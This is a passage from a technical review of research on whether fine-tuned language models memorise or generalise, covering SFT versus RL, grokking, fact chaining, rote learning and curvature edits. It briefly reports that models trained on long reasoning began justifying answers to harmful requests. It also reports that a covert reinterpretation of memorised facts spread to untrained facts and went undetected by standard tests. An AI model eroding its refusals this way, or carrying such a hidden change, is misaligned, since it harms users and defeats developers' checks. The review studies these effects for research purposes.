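| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in all four cases, and reinforcement learning made it better. The gains in the card game were small, but the drop in navigation after supervised fine-tuning was large. This drop is hard to explain fully by the model continuing to use the compass names. The commands for moving forward and stopping are the same under both rules, so a model that only kept the compass names should have scored more than 1.3%, unless nearly every scored step was a turn.

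Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of the tasks without changing the rules. After training on black suits, the model's success rate with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning. After training on routes in New York, its success rate on routes in nine cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning. That test has only 18 routes, so the model went from completing 3 routes to completing 14 with reinforcement learning and 2 with supervised fine-tuning.

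The two methods differed in more than the training objective. During reinforcement learning, the model could try a card puzzle up to five times, with feedback after each attempt, and the test also allowed repeated attempts. The supervised examples contained a single perfect answer. When Chu and colleagues used supervised examples that included failed attempts and feedback, performance under the changed rule still fell. But the number of attempts did matter for reinforcement learning, whose gain under the changed rule was 0.48 points with one attempt per puzzle in training and 5.99 points with ten.

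Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage before it. Without that stage, the model's responses were too disorganised to receive useful rewards, but after too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rule.

### Training on one fixed prompt

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but a test with changed rules does not measure copying. A supervised model could fail it by ignoring the sentence that states the rule, since that sentence was the same in every training prompt and the model could learn the training task without using it.

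In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with two text models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, they gave the models prompts with a new rule but marked the answers by the training rule. A model that ignores the stated rule should do well on this control and badly when its answers are marked by the new rule. They also tried two changes to the training data: prompts that gave the face cards various values, and solutions that included reasoning steps. The table shows Llama's card-game results as percentages.

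| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one prompt | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning steps, one prompt | 96 | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| Reasoning steps, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0 |

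The first row supports their explanation. Llama failed completely under the new rules but scored 68% on the control, almost as high as its score with the usual prompt. It could still play the game but was using the old rule as a shortcut. Varied prompts removed the shortcut and raised accuracy to 64% when face cards counted as 5.

Varied prompts reached only 6% on Chu and colleagues' own rule (fourth column), although Lin and colleagues say that such prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. That rule changes the arithmetic as well as the instruction, because it uses numbers above 10, which the model never trained on.

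Actual memorisation may explain the difference between 64% and 6%. Under the training rule, every hand is four numbers from 1 to 10, which allows only 715 combinations if order is ignored. Lin and colleagues used 10,000 training examples, enough to include most of the solvable combinations several times. When face cards count as 5, the hand is still one of the 715, so Llama could convert the cards to numbers using the rule in the prompt and then recall a stored formula. When they count as 11, 12 and 13, no stored formula fits. Llama may instead have learned some arithmetic that it could not extend to larger numbers without written working. Leaving some combinations out of training would distinguish between the two explanations, as with the number comparisons that BERT learned.

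Models fine-tuned on solutions with reasoning steps solved 86% to 89% of hands with numbers they had never trained on, and about 80% when a card was worth between 14 and 19. Recall cannot explain these results, so supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to play the game, provided that the solutions show how to find an answer.

The second task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the test, Lin and colleagues renamed the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Llama scored 0% on every renaming after training on answers with the usual names, and 85% to 91% when random words replaced those names in training. With reasoning steps but the usual names, it scored between 21% and 43%, so varied prompts mattered more here than in the card game.

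The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. For each method, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) with the best average score on the tests themselves, which somewhat inflates all the scores. The supervised models were trained on reasoning steps from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning, so their results partly reflect reinforcement learning too. Their reinforcement learning on Sokoban also worked poorly for Llama, which solved only 43% of puzzles even in the training version.

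Varied prompts might also help with knights-and-knaves puzzles, where models failed almost completely when knights became liars.

### Longer training on reasoning steps

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, models trained on answers with one prompt usually improved briefly under new instructions, and then their scores fell to near zero. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite order when testing models on other subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model that had only been pretrained, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, it was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little on some other tests and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had exceeded its original scores.

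Early in training, the model's responses also became very long and often followed unproductive lines of reasoning. They grew shorter as accuracy recovered. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that the model first imitates the outward form of long reasoning and only later learns to use it.

They also compared three schedules of 640 training steps each. The table shows scores as percentages. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

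| Training of Qwen3-14B | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| About 20,000 problems once, 32 per step | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| About 2,500 problems eight times, 32 per step | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| About 20,000 problems eight times, 256 per step | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The two schedules with 32 problems per step process the same number of examples, but the model trained on fewer problems with more repetition scored 13 points higher in science. Repetition encourages memorisation, but memorised solutions to mathematics problems are of little use for science questions, so the model must have learned something more general from the repeated examples. Ren and colleagues attribute the further improvement in the last row to its greater variety of problems. That schedule also processes eight times as many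 examples, so variety may not be the only reason.

Part of the gain could come from learning to give a clear final answer, which a pretrained model often fails to do. As a control, Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with only the short final solutions, leaving out the long reasoning before them. Its science score rose by 4 points, compared with 19 after training on the full solutions, so most of the gain depended on the long reasoning.

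The subject of the training problems mattered less than one might expect. In a further experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained only on long worked solutions to Countdown, a game much like Chu and colleagues' card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its scores rose to 41.7% on AIME24 and 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Training on short solutions written by people, some with missing steps, instead lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and longer training brought little or no recovery.

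Smaller models gained less from the same data. Qwen3-8B improved by 9 points in science but only 2 in programming, where the larger model had gained 18. The 4-billion-parameter version also recovered after its early decline, but gained less than the largest model. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. Size is not the only factor. InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters but was weaker at reasoning to begin with, and it gained less than one point on an easier mathematics test from training on Countdown.

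Transfer to new kinds of question can be harmful. After training on the long mathematics solutions, all three of the larger models became much more likely to answer harmful requests. They often produced reasoning that justified answering, for example that the information was for educational purposes. Training on the short final solutions had a much smaller effect. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own refusals as another obstacle.

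### The solution methods that the data cover

The usual comparison with supervised fine-tuning also gives reinforcement learning more solutions to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with both methods and tested it on 12 tasks from other fields. The model wrote eight solutions per problem during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally uses one.

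Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the 12 tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem raised it less. Hou and colleagues then trained the supervised model on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and it nearly matched reinforcement learning. It matched reinforcement learning when they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps in those solutions were right. The supervised model did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

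This shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce the same transfer, given suitable data. Developers may still need reinforcement learning, though, because most of the best data came from a model trained with it.

Some of the original difference also looks like a problem of answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, well below chance, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. This test alone accounts for almost 4 points of the difference in the average over 12 tasks.

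Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of more data to the wider range of solution methods it contains. They used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and answered more questions correctly with them. This is a correlation, since larger sets also provide more practice with every method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also uses the training data to explain the difference between RL and SFT, in models that handle pictures and text, and proposes filtering the data to reduce it.

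Hou and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a much simpler model. Each question in it has $K$ correct answers, each reached by its own method. Let $p_{l,k}$ be the share of training solutions to question $l$ that use method $k$, and let Eval be the average probability of a right answer on new questions that only one method can solve. For supervised fine-tuning,

$$1-\mathrm{Eval}=O(K^{-3})\;\text{ if every tested } p_{l,k}\ge\tfrac{1}{\log K},\qquad \mathrm{Eval}\le\tfrac12\;\text{ if every tested } p_{l,k}\le\tfrac1K$$

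Reinforcement learning achieves the small error for every method. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model has one attention layer. Its output layer is fixed and already connects each clue in a question to the matching answer, so training only has to teach the model where to look.
- In the supervised data, one method dominates each question, and all the others are rare.
- Both kinds of training take a single step, starting from attention weights of zero.
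- Reinforcement learning maximises the exact expected reward, summed over all correct answers.
- The vectors for different tokens are at right angles, and questions are very long compared with the number of methods.

The theorem's assumption of exact rewards favours reinforcement learning, because the model then receives credit for every correct method from the start. In practice, a model is rewarded only for solutions it writes, so it may never produce a rare method and be rewarded for it.

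The condition for supervised fine-tuning is also stricter than it looks. The shares for one question add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ methods can each have a share of at least $1/\log K$, which is only four methods when $K = 100$. Collecting more solutions of the same kind adds examples of a rare method but doesn't necessarily raise its share. The theorem is therefore a more direct argument for a more even mix of methods than for a larger data set.

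### Over-memorisation

Ren and colleagues' results favour longer training, but Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found damage from it that ordinary test accuracy does not detect. They measured how probable a model finds the reference solution to a test problem, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{ppl}=\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr)$$

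where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half on average (a geometric average), and higher values mean that the solution surprised it more. Ruan and colleagues use "over-memorisation" for a state in which a model has memorised its training data to excess, its perplexity on test solutions is high, and its test accuracy is still good. (Researchers on image networks have used the same word for sudden high confidence in certain training pictures.)

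The main comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on mathematics problems with LoRA. Perplexity on the test solutions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose several-fold between the third and tenth passes over the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1 | 72.4 |
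| Six mathematics sets from other sources, average | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The neutral sentences, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," lowered the model's score by 1.5 points after three passes and by 4 points after ten. As with robust overfitting in image networks, ordinary test accuracy does not show the decline.

The decline is modest, however, and one of the six other sets showed an improvement. High perplexity by itself is also weak evidence of memorisation. Most problems have several valid solutions, and a model that gives most of the probability to its own solution will give little to the reference solution, even if it worked its own out rather than memorising it. Ruan and colleagues report the same pattern in other fields, but their science result adds little because accuracy on GPQA levelled off at about 25%, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions.

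The findings of Ren and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues mostly concern different stages of training. Ren and colleagues' model, Qwen3-14B, processed about 164,000 examples in eight passes. Ruan and colleagues' default training set has 100,000 examples, so their model had processed about 300,000 after three passes, when they still considered it normal. The solutions in that set were also much shorter and presumably easier to learn. Ren and colleagues' model may have needed eight passes to reach the stage where Ruan and colleagues' comparison begins.

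Both teams also found that more intensive training eventually harms the model. Ruan and colleagues saw over-memorisation at both high and low learning rates, but it took more passes to appear at low rates. When Ren and colleagues doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes, and kept the rate constant instead of lowering it gradually, Qwen3-14B did worse on most tests, including mathematics. Training for 16 passes at the original rate, lowered gradually, did not cause this decline.

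The two teams' results could still conflict, because the teams used different measurements. Qwen3-14B might have improved at science while becoming more sensitive to the wording of prompts. Measuring perplexity and the effect of neutral sentences at each of Ren and colleagues' checkpoints would show whether it did.

### Accuracy before copying begins

Worked solutions let researchers see when a model starts to memorise. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) had models attempt their own training problems during fine-tuning, and checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning steps exactly copied the training solution. They define pre-memorisation train accuracy as a model's accuracy on these problems before it starts copying the solutions.

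Suppose a model makes four attempts at a training problem after each pass. After the first pass, one attempt is right, and after the second, three are. None of these attempts copies the training solution. From the third pass on, the model copies that solution and is right every time. Its final accuracy on this problem is 100%, but just before copying began it was 75%. On another problem, the model might get every attempt wrong until it starts copying. Its final accuracy would also be 100%, although it never solved the problem without copying.

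Averaged over the training set, this accuracy closely predicted accuracy on test problems, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect prediction) across Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the data sets GSM8K and MATH, and various training settings. For individual problems, it also indicated whether the model would still answer correctly after a small change to the question. When Kang and colleagues collected new training data, they prioritised the kinds of problem on which this accuracy was low, and needed only half to two thirds as much data for the same result.

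The measure works for much the same reason as Feldman's score, which compares a model trained on an example with one that never saw it. Accuracy before copying is a substitute for the second model that takes no retraining. It is a rough substitute because the model has usually trained on the problem at least once before it starts to copy. A check for exact copies would also miss a model that stored the substance of a solution and reworded it.

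The measure also cannot detect shortcuts. GSM8K's training and test problems come from the same source, so a shortcut that works on the training problems also works on the test problems. In the card game, a model that always counts a king as 10 could do well on training hands before copying anything, but would still fail once the rule changed. The measure is also unsuited to training on bare answers, because a correct formula may match the training answer exactly whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

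### One checkpoint, one prompt or one model size

A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, still lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the intrinsic limitations of standard supervised fine-tuning. The experiments with varied prompts, longer training and more solutions make it hard to call these limitations intrinsic, because none of them changed the training objective. Training on mathematics clearly carries over to other subjects when Qwen3-14B is trained for eight passes, but a researcher who tested it after one pass, or tested only the version with 1.7 billion parameters, would have concluded that it does not.

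If a model can get worse before it gets better, a fall in its ordinary score after fine-tuning on adversarial data could mean that training stopped too early. It could also mean that the challenge set contradicts the ordinary data, which is how Liu, Schwartz and Smith interpreted it in inoculation by fine-tuning. Researchers have observed a fall followed by recovery in large models trained on long worked solutions, but the recovery may not occur in small classifiers trained on a few hundred labels. Plotting the ordinary and challenge scores over a longer run would show whether it does.

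The effect of a fixed prompt is easier to test. If every adversarial training example comes with the same instruction, the experimenter can change the instruction in the test and mark the answers twice, once by the new instruction and once by the old. A model that scores well only by the old instruction has learned to do the task but not to follow the instruction. If a model fails by both, the cause may be memorisation, weak reasoning or an answer in the wrong format.

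## Internal evidence from modular addition and newly taught facts

A wrong answer does not show whether a model lacks a rule or has learned it but fails to apply it. Some researchers have therefore tracked a model's activations and parameters during training. Modular addition is the clearest case, because researchers worked out the whole method a small transformer learned for it.

### A transformer that learned to add on a dial

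Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 112, 100 plus 50 is 37, because the hand passes zero once and 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on this task. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They started from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model, so everything the network learned came from the training sums.

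The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through them. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low until around 10,000 passes and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". A developer who had stopped at 5,000 passes would probably have concluded from the low accuracy on new sums that the network had only memorised.

Near copies of test sums in the training set cannot explain the final score. Reversing a sum gives the same answer, as with 100 + 50 and 50 + 100, but the training set contains the reversed version of only about 30% of test sums.

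Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. For a number $a$ it computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It combines the two numbers with the school formula $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching formula for the sine. The result is the position of $a+b$ on the circle.
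3. For each possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 if $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results to give each answer a score.

One frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With $k=35$ the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together clearly favour the right answer. The main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four networks trained from other random starting points used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

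Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on this method by splitting its output into waves of different frequencies and removing some of them. Without the key frequencies, the networks did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else instead, the main network's loss fell by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the method, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of it was already in place. Let $z(a,b)$ be the network's scores for the 113 possible answers. They can be written as

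$$z(a,b)=m+z_{\text{key}}(a,b)+z_{\text{rest}}(a,b)$$

where $m$ does not depend on $a$ or $b$, $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ at the key frequencies, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ contains everything else. The two measures are

$$\text{restricted loss}=L(m+z_{\text{key}}),\qquad \text{excluded loss}=L_{\text{train}}(m+z_{\text{rest}})$$

Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the rule, so it falls as the rule forms. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when it cannot use the rule. Memorised answers should be spread over many waves, so removing the few that the rule uses should hardly affect them. Excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it starts to depend on the rule.

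| Passes through the training sums | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 passes, training loss and test loss barely moved while the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the rule. It still got new sums wrong because the memorised part of its output interfered with the part from the rule. When the experimenters kept only the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than in the intact network. The intact network's accuracy on new sums improved suddenly once it had lost most of what it had memorised.

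Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, seems to drive the change. A network can apply the rule with smaller parameters than it needs to store memorised answers, and the sum of squared parameters fell while the rule was forming and more sharply afterwards. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism. Researchers used this account to predict, correctly, that a network can also lose its ability to generalise after gaining it, which they call "ungrokking".

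The experiment shows that held-out accuracy can miss a rule that a network has largely learned. In the invented example of restaurant reviews, a score of about 50% on new sentences from the same template counted as a sign of memorisation. That score shows that the model does not yet answer by a rule, but the model may have partly learned one. The delay also depends on the amount of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough sums, training loss and test loss fell together.

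Both measures require the key frequencies, which the experimenters read off the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries each of the 56 possible frequencies, but it still assumes that the network adds using waves. Their measures also cannot predict when test accuracy will rise.

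### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

A model can't derive facts from a rule, so it has to memorise them, but it can still use them well or badly. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts.

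One pair of training questions asks which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question asks which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, so the model has to chain the two facts. After 50 passes through a set of 1,000 facts, the models recalled at least 97% of them but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the chaining questions. Larger models did not do consistently better.

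The models did much better at a second task, naming the gene that two drugs have in common, where they got 77% to 98% correct. But that gene is also the answer to the training questions about each drug, so a model can often get it right by recalling the answer for one drug, without comparing the two.

To find out whether the facts were available inside the model when it failed to chain them, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching, the technique that others have used to locate vulnerable attention heads. They copied activations between layers of the same model:

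1. They gave the fine-tuned model a chaining question and recorded its activations after one layer, at the tokens that name the starting point ("embryo" in the example).
2. They ran the same question again. At another layer, they replaced the activations at those tokens with the recorded ones.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and checked whether the model now gave the right answer.
4. They repeated this for every pair of layers, at successive stages of fine-tuning.

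If the two layers are the same, patching changes nothing, so the score is that of the unpatched model. The method does not need a run in which the model answers correctly, so it also works on questions the model always gets wrong.

For the main test, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each question, on only the facts the question requires. They then took the copies that eventually learned to answer their chaining question and examined each at the moment it had just memorised its facts. Patching between some pair of layers fully restored the right answer in 73% of the 26 runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 63% of the 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Without patching, Llama gave the right answer in 12% of its runs and Qwen in 5%.

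The patch uses only activations from the same model on the same question, so it could not reliably produce the answer unless the model had already stored the necessary facts. Before the models had memorised the facts, patching rarely helped. A model can therefore store a fact in a form that lets it answer a direct question, while the layers that would combine that fact with another do not receive it. Dai and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do the combining and that fine-tuning first stores new facts in early or late layers.

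The percentages are probably somewhat too high as a measure of stored facts, because a run counts as a success if any pair of layers works. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which gives 992 pairs of different layers, so some successes may be accidental. The percentages also describe only the runs that later succeeded.

Dai and colleagues ran several controls on models at the end of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of biomedical chaining questions that three sizes of Qwen2.5 answered correctly after training on 1,000 facts.

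| Model | Unpatched | Asked to write out two steps | Patched with activations from an unrelated question | Patched with its own activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Activations from an unrelated question helped much less than the model's own. This comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenters put the unrelated activations only into the layer they came from, but tried the model's own in every layer. For the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, there were 36 chances of success with unrelated activations and 1,296 with its own. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the most effective patches went from early or late layers into middle ones, whereas accidental successes would be scattered. Also, in about 500 runs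 that never learned to chain, patching the tokens of the starting point scored 0.64 on average, and patching a random position scored 0.14.

The largest of these models answered 39% of the questions when it could write out the first step (third column), because the intermediate answer became part of its input. Researchers can use this simpler test to detect some unused knowledge without access to the model's activations.

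Whether the facts are in the wrong place is less certain. Moving activations from a late layer back to a middle one also sends them through some layers a second time, so the model may instead have had too few layers left for the second step after completing the first. Under either explanation, the model has stored facts it cannot use, but the remedies would differ.

Dai and colleagues tried a remedy based on their explanation by adding a penalty during fine-tuning on single facts. The penalty pulled the activations of a middle layer towards those of a later one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7%, and it still recalled 98% of the facts. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the starting point had no effect. But in trial runs with two other layers, the gain was about the same whether the penalty pulled the earlier layer towards the later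 one or the reverse. Making the layers more alike may therefore matter more than moving facts in a particular direction.

### Rote learning followed by generalisation

A model may need only a little further training to use what it has memorised. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to language models in two phases. They used five relations, such as "mother" and "author", with 100 facts for each.

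In the first phase, the model learned the facts by rote, with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". In the second phase, the experimenters fine-tuned it on ordinary questions about some of the same people, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". They then tested it on the people left out of the second phase and on new wordings.

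The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. After 20 passes of rote learning, it answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. A second phase, consisting of one pass through questions about 50 facts per relation, all in a single wording, raised this to 76% on ten new wordings. With ten training wordings instead of one, it reached 91%. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, which is a lenient standard. The probability of giving exactly the right name immediately rose from 0.18 to 0.79 for questions that used the trained wording but asked about facts not included in the second phase. For new wordings it rose only from 0 to 0.17.

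More rote learning led to better results later. The table shows accuracy for the "author" relation after one pass through questions about 50 of the 100 facts.

| Passes of rote learning | Accuracy with the meaningless token, before the second phase | Accuracy on new wordings, after the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Between 6 and 10 passes, accuracy with the token was already at its maximum, but the later accuracy on new wordings kept rising. The model evidently continued to strengthen its knowledge of the facts after it could recite them all. In another test, eight passes over a single fact in a single wording were enough for 75% accuracy on new wordings. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially in the second phase.

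The model already knew from pretraining what a mother is and how people ask about one. The second phase seems to have connected the meaningless token to that knowledge, which made all the facts stored under the token available at once. The model did not learn to work out who anyone's mother is, since nothing in the data would allow that. Consistent with such a connection, the token's activations became more similar to those for new wordings of the same relation (from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means identical direction) and no more similar to those for unrelated questions. When Wu and colleagues had the model memorise the pairs of names without any token, it did not generalise.

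Feldman's score would still classify all of these answers as memorised, because a model that had never seen the fact could not give the answer. A model can therefore memorise an answer and still be able to use it in new contexts. A test with reworded questions would reveal this ability, but it would not show that the model had learned a rule.

Questions that required more than rewording remained difficult. After learning some of the facts in reverse, the model answered 26% of reversed questions, such as who someone's child is, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 14% both without rote learning and after 15 passes of it, then rose to 36% after 20. Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper memorisation helps reasoning, but in this experiment the conclusion rests mainly on the 36% result. When they put both facts into the prompt, the model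 answered 95% of the questions correctly. As in Dai and colleagues' experiment, the model had more trouble combining facts from memory than facts in the prompt.

The same flexibility can be misused. Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorised 100 facts about mothers and trained it to interpret 50 of them as cases of abuse. The model then interpreted the other 50 as abuse too. It still answered the original questions correctly, so a developer who tested only those questions would not have noticed the change.

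### Separating memorisation from reasoning by loss curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, which does not require knowing a model's algorithm. It divides the model's parameters according to how widely the model uses them. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. Earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the parameters can destroy the stored answer.

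Averaging curvature over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in the parameters affects all of 1,000 examples, with a curvature of 1 for each, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction stores the answer to a single example, with a curvature of 50 for that example and 0 for the rest, so its average is only 0.05. Directions that affect a single example therefore look flat on average compared with directions that many examples share.

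Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it for one parameter matrix $W$ at a time. They run the model on a large sample of text and record the activations $a$ that enter the matrix and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output. From these they compute the averages $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, which are its main independent directions, and $\mu_j$ their eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the sample uses each. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the same for $G$. The approximate curvature for a pair of directions is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edited matrix keeps only the set $S$ of pairs with the highest curvature:

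$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\bigl(u_i^\top W v_j\bigr)\,u_i v_j^\top$$

For language models, they kept just enough pairs to account for 60% of the total curvature, and edited three of the later layers. The calculation does not require knowing which examples the model has memorised, but choosing the layers did, because they compared layers by how well the edit removed memorised text.

In the most direct test, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures, which it could only memorise. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned enough about the classes to recognise most of the mislabelled pictures, and the memorised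 labels had been overriding this knowledge, much as memorised sums masked the rule in modular addition.

In OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the edit reduced word-for-word recitation of memorised training text from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recitation of well-known historical quotations, which were not used to choose the layers, fell to 16.1%. A rival method, which must be trained on examples of memorised text, left it at 60%. The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

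The edit also damaged some abilities far more than others. The table shows what share of its original accuracy the model kept on several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

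The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on the heads of companies but changed little on facts that come up often, such as a country's largest city. In mathematics, the model sometimes still reasoned correctly but miscalculated. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues allow for two explanations. The model may have memorised its arithmetic, or arithmetic may depend on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Averaging over ordinary text would make such a mechanism look flat even if it applied a general rule. The method distinguishes parameters used by many examples from those used by few, which separates rules from memorisation only if examples that need the rule are common in the sample.

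This limitation is serious for adversarial training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred difficult sentences with negation and then measures curvature on ordinary text. A real improvement in handling negation might affect so few sentences in that text that the edit removes it along with the memorised examples. Measuring curvature on a sample with many new negated sentences would make the test fairer.

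Average curvature also does not show which examples a model has memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a related measure, curvature with respect to the input, in image-generating models. During training, this curvature begins to differ between training and validation images when the model starts to memorise. But the measure does not show how often the model copies a particular image. For that, the paper uses the change in loss when the image is left out of training, which is close to Feldman's score.

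### Known rules, clean contrasts and larger models

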